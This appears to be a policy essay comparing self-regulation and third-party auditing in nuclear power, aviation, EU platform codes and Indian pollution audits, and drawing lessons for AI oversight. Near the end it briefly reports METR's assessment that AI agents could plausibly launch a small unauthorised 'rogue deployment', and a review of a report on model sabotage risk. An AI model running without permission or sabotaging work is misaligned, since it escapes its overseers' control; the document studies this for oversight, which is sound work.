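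INPO's most famous case began in 1984, when its inspectors found serious safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including operators asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not respond adequately to repeated visits and letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. When the company submitted a recovery plan, an INPO panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. King and Lenox, borrowing Rees's phrase, call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They argue that INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care failed because a regulator could punish firms that cheated.

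Peach Bottom supports that explanation, but the industry's overall record is harder to interpret. The oil spill commission reports that automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer and that radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level. However, nearly all the utilities joined INPO at the same time, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so researchers cannot isolate INPO's contribution by comparing members with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give this problem as a reason for studying the chemical industry instead.

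The system also missed serious problems. In 1984 an NRC team examined management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and failed to spot equipment weaknesses that soon disabled the system feeding water to the reactor's steam generators. The NRC then began to inspect safety hardware in depth. In 2002 workers at the same plant found that leaking acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Years of inspections by the NRC and INPO had not caught the damage.

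#### Keeping the public out

INPO does not publish its evaluations. Its officials argue that employees talk more openly to inspectors in confidence, and that a utility facing public criticism would aim to meet legal requirements rather than exceed them. In 1992 a federal appeals court protected this kind of secrecy. According to the Department of Justice's account of the case, the court ruled that the government may withhold business information that a company hands over voluntarily and would not normally release.

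Congress worried that the NRC would come to rely on INPO and asked its auditors, the GAO, to investigate. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991) found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's reports, but could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. The NRC had kept less distance in 1982, when it cut one type of team inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

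The auditors also found that the public was less informed when the NRC relied on INPO's warnings. The NRC normally published notices about faults that could affect several plants, but about 12 times in two years it decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. In one case, three plants had had trouble with the same type of relief valve. Information about the pattern was available to every utility through INPO, but not to people living near the plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

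The campaign group Public Citizen compared 56 INPO documents with the NRC's assessments of the same plants and reached a harsher conclusion. It argued that the NRC had failed to address issues that INPO raised in all eight areas it evaluated, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Public Citizen opposed the industry, but it compared what the two bodies had written about each plant, whereas the government auditors relied mainly on files and interviews about procedure. Confidentiality made it hard for anyone else to repeat the comparison.

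In September 2026 the NRC, the regulator behind INPO, proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules for existing and new plants (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). The stated aims are to remove outdated requirements and allow more flexibility. If the final rules reduce inspection, INPO will have a weaker regulator behind it, and INPO's record under the old rules will be a less reliable guide.

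### Aviation: company employees as the regulator's inspectors

A new airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every design, so it lets qualified employees of the manufacturers do some of the checks. At Boeing these employees are called "authorized representatives". Boeing pays them, but they act for the FAA when they approve a design. Before 2009 the FAA appointed such engineers and dealt with them directly. Since then Boeing has selected and managed them through an internal unit.

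The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds.

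The House of Representatives' Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months. Its main preliminary findings (2020) included production pressure at Boeing, faulty technical assumptions, concealment from the FAA and pilots, and "inherent conflicts of interest" among the authorized representatives.

The conflicts had practical effects. In 2016 one representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design, according to Business Jet Traveler's account of the final report. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidelines. Boeing did not share that result, and the law did not require it to. Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal for enforced self-regulation would have made it a crime to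 keep an overruled safety concern from the regulator.

The final report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also criticised "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Boeing had hidden information from the FAA, but after the Lion Air crash the agency's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA still left the MAX in service while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the crash in Ethiopia.

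In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but changed its terms:

- Manufacturers must give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can steer the aircraft without the pilot's command.
- The FAA must approve the individuals who act on its behalf and assign its own advisers to work with them.
- Managers who interfere with a representative's work for the FAA risk civil penalties.
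- The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.

Boeing had reorganised its unit to make retaliation harder, but an expert panel required by the Act found in February 2024 that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions. In January 2024, a fuselage panel had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA responded by capping production of the aircraft at 38 a month, a penalty more severe than a fine but less severe than a grounding. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

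The FAA still delegates safety work to Boeing in 2026, having renewed the company's authority for three years from June 2025. It had taken back the final safety sign-off on each new MAX in 2019 and on each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's checks with a regular sample of aircraft checked by its own staff.

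### How far the cases resemble AI

The three arrangements differ in several ways at once:

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Boeing's representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate among firms | Shared reputation, but firms compete | Shared reputation and insurer; little competition | Weak: a rival can gain from Boeing's troubles |
| Regulator's own expertise | Government had no role in checking the codes | NRC inspectors at every plant | FAA depended heavily on Boeing |
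| Power to punish | Expulsion, never used | NRC shutdown; loss of insurance | Grounding, used after the second crash |
| Outside access | Public emissions data, but no outside audits at first | NRC could read reports; the public could not | Concerns stayed inside Boeing |

AI resembles nuclear power in that it has only a handful of leading developers, and a disaster at one might bring strict rules for all. The resemblance is weaker on competition. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they did not lose customers when their engineers helped a neighbouring plant. AI developers sell to the same customers and guard their methods from each other. The same difficulty came up when the oil spill commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The head of the federal offshore regulator warned that companies might resist inspections that could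 reveal confidential technology to competitors. The commission added that executives would need assurances that cooperating on safety would not lead to antitrust claims.

The accident results from Responsible Care suggest that firms willingly learn from each other when a failure would hurt them directly. An AI developer would lose a great deal if someone stole its model's files, so it has good reason to exchange warnings about theft with its rivals. It has less reason to adopt a rival's stricter test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, because the test could delay a release and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

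It also matters which organisation runs a safety body. The oil spill commission insisted that a safety body for oil stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because the institute lobbied against regulation. Responsible Care had that flaw, since a trade association ran it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, but not to inspect or grade its members.

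INPO's inspections would be difficult to copy for AI. American reactors stay in one place for decades and use few designs, so a visit every two years still catches most changes, but an AI developer might release several models in that time. INPO's staffing practices would be easier to copy. Loans of staff and industry-level pay would help an AI evaluator keep up with developers, provided that nobody inspected their own employer. Evaluators would also need longer access to each model than they get now.

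In expertise, AI regulators are closer to the FAA than to the NRC. The NRC carried out roughly 6,000 routine inspections a year, by GAO's count, so it could compare INPO's findings with its own. A regulator that receives only a developer's test results has nothing to compare them with. Boeing's case suggests that a regulator can partly remedy this by continuing to do some checks itself after delegating most of them. An AI regulator could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests without saying in advance which ones.

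The power to punish is harder to transfer to AI. A nuclear plant or an airliner can't operate without a government's permission, which a regulator can withdraw. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict a model after release but does not require a licence beforehand. Insurance can't easily fill the gap. The nuclear insurer could refuse cover to a utility that left INPO, whereas a developer can generally release a model without insurance against severe harm. An AI insurer would also have little experience on which to base its premiums. The 737 MAX case does support the earlier prediction that withdrawing permission hurts a company more than a fine. Boeing put the cost of the 20-month grounding at around $20 billion, while the criminal fine in its 2021 settlement was $244 million.

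In these cases, withholding information from the public did less damage than withholding it from the regulator. INPO's grades were confidential, but NRC inspectors could read its reports. Boeing's concerns never reached the FAA. This supports letting an AI regulator see dangerous test results in full, even where the public gets only edited summaries. Groups like Public Citizen may still not trust the regulator to act on those results.

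The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme suggests that outsiders are more useful when they check an industry's claims than when they trust them. Two business-school researchers, King and Lenox, were able to discover that the celebrated programme was not delivering because they had comparable figures, which the law required every large plant to publish. They warn that such a study would be nearly impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent inventory, and one would be harder to build because nobody can measure a model's danger by weight, as plants can with chemical releases. But a law could make developers publish some comparable facts, such as how many days outside testers had with each model and whether they tested the version that went on sale.

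### What three chosen cases can establish

Case histories can show how oversight works or fails, but not how often. At Peach Bottom, INPO, an industry body, used a regulator's power to force out bad management. In the 737 MAX case, a company kept its own employees' warnings from the regulator those employees were supposed to serve. INPO's founders faced an unusual combination of fear, few firms and little competition, so their success is weak evidence of how likely similar efforts are to succeed elsewhere.

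Writers also choose their cases knowing how they turned out. Aviation appears here because two aircraft crashed, although regulators had delegated in the same way for years while air travel was very safe. In January 2011, before the crashes, the oil spill commission's report cited INPO and aviation's use of private engineers to certify designs as examples of industries policing themselves because every firm's reputation is at stake.

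## Earlier European codes for online platforms

The largest social media platforms signed an EU code on hate speech in 2016 and another on disinformation in 2018. Both started as voluntary promises and gained a formal role in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. That makes them the closest legal precedent for the EU's AI code of practice. Outsiders regularly tested whether companies were keeping their promises under the hate speech code, a check that the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme lacked at first.

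### Testing the hate speech code

In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to take down illegal posts. Eight more services joined by 2022. The code carried no fines. The Commission relied on publicity instead, and organised "monitoring rounds" that worked roughly as Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes:

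1. For about six weeks, non-profit groups and a few public bodies looked for posts that they considered illegal under their country's criminal law.
2. They reported each post with the tools available to any user.
3. If the platform ignored a report, groups with "trusted flagger" status could report the post again through a special channel.
4. The groups recorded whether the platform reviewed the report, how long it took, and whether the post came down.
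5. The Commission combined the data and published the results.

The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) gives the first results. The Commission published further fact sheets under that title in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and under the title *Countering illegal hate speech online* in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

| Fieldwork | Reports sent | Reviewed within 24 hours | Posts removed |
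|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| Mar–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| Nov–Dec 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| Nov–Dec 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| Nov–Dec 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| Mar–Apr 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| Mar–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The Commission later described 71% in 2020 as the peak, but that figure came from fieldwork in late 2019, and the previous round had reached 71.7%.

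The early improvement was too large to have come from adding new countries to the sample. Between the first two rounds, the removal rate rose from 4% to 82% in Italy and from 11% to 76% in Austria. But the code may not have caused all of the improvement. In 2017 Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal with illegal posts, so companies had a good reason to hire more reviewers even without the code.

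The later decline is harder to interpret because the average depends on who sends the reports. In late 2019, one Lithuanian group sent 1,002 of the 4,364 reports, and platforms removed 94% of the posts reported from Lithuania. Without Lithuania, the removal rate was about 70% in 2018, 64% in 2019 and just over 60% in 2021. The decline therefore probably began earlier and was more gradual than the published averages suggest.

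Most of the drop in removals concerned the most serious posts. Platforms removed 85.5% of reported calls for murder or violence in 2018 but only 69.6% in 2022. For posts that insulted a group with defamatory words or pictures, the rate hardly changed, from 58.5% to 59.1%. If platforms had simply become more careful about free speech, removals of the milder posts should have fallen more.

### What the tests missed

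A platform that deleted every post anyone reported would have scored 100%. The groups did not report any lawful posts as a control, so the results contain no estimate of wrongful removals. No independent party settled disagreements about what was illegal. In 2022 Facebook disputed 15.5% of the cases it received, Instagram 16.4% and YouTube 3%.

The tests also covered only posts that the groups had found and reported, so they could not show how much hate speech a platform carried. A company with good automatic filters might even do badly, because the posts left for the groups to find would be the difficult ones.

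The Commission also told companies roughly when the tests would happen, and a sudden rise in reports from the same organisations would have shown them that a test had started. One participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test.

Non-profit groups checked this suspicion by running their own unannounced rounds, mostly with EU money. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) compared the results of 658 reports sent in five countries with official results from the same countries a few weeks earlier. Platforms removed almost the same share of reported posts in both rounds, 60.5% in the unannounced one and 62.8% in the official one. But the share of reports they reviewed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower in the unannounced round, and they replied to the sender far less often. *Final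 Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) again found similar removal rates on most platforms. The exception was YouTube, which removed 37% of reported posts in the unannounced round and 92% in the official one. The 2022 comparison is weaker evidence because the groups sent only 269 reports to five platforms.

Advance notice therefore seems to have affected speed and replies more consistently than removals. Clearing a queue faster for six weeks is presumably easier for a company than changing its judgment of what counts as hate speech.

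Ordinary users often got worse treatment than the organisations testing the system. In 2022 the removal rate for reports sent through the trusted channel was 25.4 percentage points higher than for ordinary users' reports, compared with 4.8 points higher in 2018. A Slovak group found a similar difference in *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that expert organisations reported through special channels, while Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' reports.

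The Commission held no official monitoring rounds in 2023 or 2024. It resumed them in November 2025 under a revised code, which sets platforms a target of reviewing at least half of all reports within 24 hours. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) concluded that the platforms had kept this commitment. But the *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) by INACH, the network of non-profits that coordinated the fieldwork, found that YouTube reviewed only 20% of reports within 24 hours and gave no sign of having assessed 74%.

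The two sides may disagree because they counted different cases. Every platform in the test except X (formerly Twitter) disputed a significant share of the reports or classified them as errors, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel. INACH accepts that its members used different channels, which made their results harder to compare, but it also complains that the platforms' reporting tools are complex and opaque. A company that designs the reporting system has some influence over which reports count as valid.

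### The disinformation code and its rewriting

Criminal law defines hate speech, but most disinformation is legal. The EU's 2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation therefore concentrated on related problems and measures, such as advertising revenue for misleading websites, the labelling of political adverts, fake accounts, and researchers' access to data. Platforms and advertising associations wrote its 15 commitments, while academics, journalists and civil-society groups could only give advice. Each signatory chose which commitments to accept and reported annually on its own progress.

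The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) credits the code with some real gains. Platforms opened public libraries of political adverts in the EU for the first time, which let outsiders see, for example, that Facebook had carried about 444,000 such adverts between March and September 2019. The Commission also found serious weaknesses:

- **Figures that nobody could compare.** Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months, but platforms gave global totals for this kind of activity. The Commission couldn't tell what difference their work had made in Europe.
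- **No outside check.** The signatories had promised to choose an independent organisation to review their reports, and never managed to engage one.
- **Poor access for researchers.** Platforms made private deals with selected academics. European researchers widely regarded the supply of data as "episodic and arbitrary".
- **Gaps in membership.** WhatsApp had not signed, and neither had any individual advertiser. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some disinformation spread through platforms outside the code.

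Věra Jourová, the Commission's vice-president for values and transparency, responded that it was time to go beyond self-regulation, as EU Neighbours South reported.

The 2022 version of the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures. According to the code's Transparency Centre, signatories also agreed on performance indicators and set up a public website for their reports and a permanent task force to update the code. Fact-checkers and campaign groups could now sign alongside companies. EDMO's *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) explains that large platforms had to report twice a year.

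These changes mainly improved reporting and did less about verification. Companies could still leave blanks in their reports. In 2023, The Journal, an Irish news site, quoted a complaint that platforms had often left out data or given irrelevant answers.

### Fewer promises once the code gained legal weight

In July 2025 the disinformation code became a formal "code of conduct" under the Digital Services Act. Auditors would check each year whether the largest platforms were keeping their commitments, and the Commission could use the code as a benchmark to judge whether a platform was doing enough about serious risks. An EU official told Euronews (2025) that signing the code would not "presume innocence".

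Platforms reduced their commitments before the change. Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) counted the measures accepted by each of the big companies' services and found that the total fell 31%, from 855 in 2022 to 586 in January 2025. Measures on fact-checking fell by 64%, political advertising by 55%, and support for researchers by 52%.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that had itself signed the code, examined the reasons companies gave for dropping commitments in *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they no longer needed the measures on political adverts because they had banned such adverts. That is reasonable up to a point, though a ban also needs checking. LinkedIn said fact-checking was out of proportion to the platform's risks, but its own risk assessment had rated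 election misinformation as a high risk. TikTok kept some of its fact-checking promises only on condition that similar services did the same.

LinkedIn also complained of "auditing challenges", since terms such as "media literacy" were too vague to test. This suggests that legal weight itself gave companies a reason to promise less. A vague commitment carries little risk when a company assesses its own compliance, but it becomes a legal risk when an auditor has to decide whether the company has met it. Some of the lost commitments may therefore already have had little value.

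The law limits the damage when a platform refuses a measure, because the platform must then show that it deals with the risk at least as well in some other way. Whether this works depends on how closely the Commission examines the alternatives. The Commission can't compel membership. According to Digital Journal, an EU official admitted to reporters that if Meta decided to withdraw, "we cannot force them to stay".

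### What the state could do after X left

Twitter, soon to be renamed X, withdrew from the disinformation code in May 2023. Under the 2018 arrangement, it would then have had no further obligations. But the Digital Services Act was about to apply to every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not it had signed a code, and allowed fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

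The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It gave three grounds:

- X sold its blue "verified" mark to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who they were, which misled users about which accounts to trust.
- Its library of adverts left out important information, such as who had paid, and was slow and difficult to use.
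- It put unnecessary barriers in the way of researchers who wanted public data, and its terms of service forbade them to collect it automatically.

The Commission punished X for breaching legal duties, not for leaving the code or allowing false posts. Officials could establish these breaches by looking at X's design, terms and procedures. The Commission was still investigating how X handled illegal content and information manipulation, which required much harder judgments.

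The fine shows that a government can still penalize a company that leaves a code, provided the law itself imposes duties on the company. But the fine came two and a half years after X left, and an AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

### A legal right to data

The third ground for the fine concerned a right that the Digital Services Act gives to researchers. Article 40 of the Act replaced the platforms' private deals with two legal routes. Researchers studying serious risks in the EU, including those at non-profit organisations, can ask a very large platform for data that is already public, such as posts and the number of people who viewed them. "Vetted" researchers can also obtain internal data, for example on how a platform recommends content. The second route works as follows:

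1. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually in Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding, and can keep the data secure. The researcher must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request.
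4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides.

This second route opened only in October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules took effect. The route for public data is older and has worked poorly. Besides fining X, the Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made it so burdensome to request data that researchers often got partial or unreliable data.

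Even basic statistics depended on the companies' willingness to report them. Democracy Reporting International points out that the only figures on how many requests platforms accepted or refused came from reports under the voluntary disinformation code. In 2025, every platform also withdrew from the commitment to help fund an independent body that would vet researchers.

Article 40 provides only some of the information rights in Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, and none of its other parts. Researchers whom a platform refuses still rely largely on a regulator to enforce their right to data, and X could obstruct them for two years before it paid anything. But the right gave the Commission a specific breach to punish, and researchers who had failed to get data could supply the evidence. The EU's AI Act gives outside researchers no comparable right to a developer's data.

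### The free-speech objection

A code lets a government press companies to remove posts "voluntarily", without passing a law and defending it in court, as it would normally have to do to restrict speech. The hate speech code made this more worrying because companies agreed to check reported posts against their own rules first and against national law only where necessary. A platform could therefore remove a lawful post after a report, and the person who wrote it would have no government decision to challenge. The monitoring rounds counted every reported post left up as a failure. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the EU's rules as "censorship".

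The European Commission replied to part of this in 2019, saying that platforms should remove only illegal content and that a 72% removal rate was satisfactory because some of the reported posts might be lawful. This is sensible, but the Commission had no figures showing that the 28% left online were the lawful ones. Democracy Reporting International argues more broadly that enforcing the EU's rules makes platforms more transparent and so protects users' speech and right to information.

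Some platform rules are more likely than others to lead to the removal of people's opinions. Requiring X to say who paid for an advert does not do this, but judging a platform by how many posts it deletes might, unless someone also counts the mistaken deletions. The binding Digital Services Act protects users better in this respect than the voluntary 2016 code did, because it gives them a right to an explanation and an appeal when a platform removes their post.

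For AI, the objection is strongest against rules on what a chatbot may say about politics or religion, and much weaker against a requirement to test whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

### How the three parties performed

Only companies could remove posts, change their systems or produce internal figures, and they did all three under pressure. Their reports on themselves were unreliable, and they treated their promises as negotiable once breaking them might have consequences.

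Civil-society groups were capable testers. They knew the languages and the national laws, and groups with little money produced the best evidence about the hate speech code. Some also gained influence with companies. After TikTok joined the code in 2020, it approached the monitoring groups and offered them trusted-flagger status. But many told Michalon that the work took a lot of staff time, and much of their funding came from the EU. The Commission and the companies also kept them out of the negotiations over the revised hate speech code in 2023 and 2024, even though the Digital Services Act provides for civil society to help draft such codes.

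The Commission could bring companies into talks, pay for the tests and, once it had a law, impose fines. It was less convincing as a neutral judge, because it had promoted the codes and wanted them to succeed. In 2019 it announced that the hate speech results confirmed "self-regulation works". When it cancelled the 2023 round of tests, a Commission official said this was because the code was being revised. Someone from one of the monitoring groups told Michalon that the Commission had not wanted to put extra pressure on companies during the talks.

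Non-profit groups could use similar methods on public chatbots. They could open ordinary accounts, send dangerous requests without warning, and record how often a model refuses. The test would also need harmless requests, because otherwise a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. But this would cover only what an ordinary user can see, not a developer's internal test results or unreleased models.

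## Who can test and audit

A developer that can choose its own auditor may choose a lenient one. The best evidence on how much that choice matters comes from a field experiment with factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's waste water and smoke, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As a safeguard, the rules barred audit firms from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

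Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that the audit rule covered. A random draw left 240 plants under the old rules and put 233 under new ones, which had four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
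2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund and nothing from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same engineers took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings at these plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only about 56% were, so about 29% of all readings were false passes. Auditors also favoured numbers that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings.

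The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same season and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings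 lowers it to 0.11.

The most polluting plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the pollution limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but every auditor under the new rules became eligible at once. They also found tentative signs that a recent recheck made auditors more careful. Higher auditor income is an unlikely explanation, since the same audit firms kept filing less accurate reports elsewhere. The changes probably also depend on each other. A flat fee does little if the plant can still shop for an auditor, and a randomly chosen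 auditor can still take a bribe if nobody repeats the readings.

In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, by 3ie, which helped pay for the experiment, reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to set the fee in advance.

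*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) found a similar pattern in almost 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when the same person had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. These are correlations, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways. But the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, and the result on repeat visits suggests that familiarity can weaken an audit even if the factory doesn't pay for it.

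### Public bodies or private auditors

The Gujarat experiment compared two ways of using private auditors, so it doesn't show when a government should do the auditing itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) approaches that question by looking at who does what in nine existing audit regimes. Eight are American: aircraft certification, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

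They scored each regime as low, medium or high (1, 2 or 3) on a set of factors. Five matter most for the argument:

- how uncertain the risks are, judged by the length of the technical standards and the share of them still in draft;
- how badly a failure could harm outsiders;
- how sensitive the information is that an auditor sees;
- how costly it is to verify a company's claims, judged by how invasive the tests have to be;
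- how far a few firms dominate the market.

Public bodies do more of the auditing in the industries with high average scores across factors such as the scarcity of skilled auditors and the amount of press attention. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43. Radio devices and company accounts both averaged 1.43, and private firms do most of the auditing in those two industries.

From this pattern Stein and colleagues derive a procedure for a government that is designing a new regime:

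1. Decide how critical the audit is. If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the information is sensitive and claims are hard to verify, the auditor must be independent of the company. That means a public body or a specialist the public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, or could build them. A large volume of routine audits favours private firms.
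3. Give each task to the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

Who can test and audit an AI model depends on how deeply the auditor has to look into it. In a black-box test, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a user would. In a white-box test, the auditor can also examine the model's internal workings. A grey-box test falls between the two.

| Audit | What it involves | Suggested auditor |
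|---|---|---|
| Governance | Reading a developer's documents on risk management, responsibilities and data | Private firms under public oversight |
| Security | Checking the protection of model files, computers and buildings | Private firms under public oversight, except for the most sensitive work |
| Standard benchmarks | Running fixed sets of questions from outside the model | Private firms under public oversight |
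| Adversarial tests for severe risks | Trying to draw out dangerous abilities with deep access to the model | Public bodies and specialists they appoint |

This division of labour is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the scoring might suggest. The study describes who audits in each industry and does not measure whether the audits work. It assumes that an arrangement works when the auditor's characteristics match the industry's risks. Financial securities show the problem with that assumption. They average 1.5, one of the lowest scores, so mainly private auditing would be acceptable under the procedure, although credit-rating agencies' failures contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Aviation scores high and has heavy public involvement, yet the American regulator missed what Boeing's employees knew about the 737 MAX.

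AI's score is also very uncertain. Stein and colleagues put it anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86, depending on how dangerous and how concentrated the industry turns out to be. AI would rank below the cybersecurity of power grids at the low end and above every other case at the high end. The recommendation that governments run the deepest tests therefore depends on a judgment that the risks are severe. Officials who doubt this could follow the same three steps and leave nearly everything to private firms.

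Testing and auditing need many people if the risks are severe. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction such as the US would need hundreds of audit staff. They reached what they call a first, rough estimate by scaling the number of government auditors in comparable industries to the American generative AI industry, which was worth $25 billion a year in 2024. METR, the best-known non-profit evaluator, lists only about 30 technical staff.

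### Access by invitation

Most outside testing of AI models still depends on an invitation from the developer. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, the kind of public body that could run the most sensitive tests, has to rely on what companies submit. METR also needed companies' agreement to run its pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

The terms for outside testers have improved a good deal since METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which it published in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes those tests as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

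METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was much closer to an audit. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working out an answer). They also shared confidential information about how their staff used and monitored AI agents internally. METR assessed whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one at that time, but could not make it hard to shut down.

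Only someone with access inside the companies could have reached that conclusion, which matters for the choice of auditor. The pilot examined models in internal use, some of which the public could not try, and the answer depended on each company's monitoring as much as on the model.

The companies had no right to approve the final report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its findings for approval. But they kept considerable control in other ways:

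- Any company could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the use of its confidential information.
- Each company could remove or anonymise confidential details about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

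METR also reviews the risk reports that developers write about their own models. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage, and reviewed both the argument and the material Anthropic had removed from the public version. Two months later, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. One fault was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

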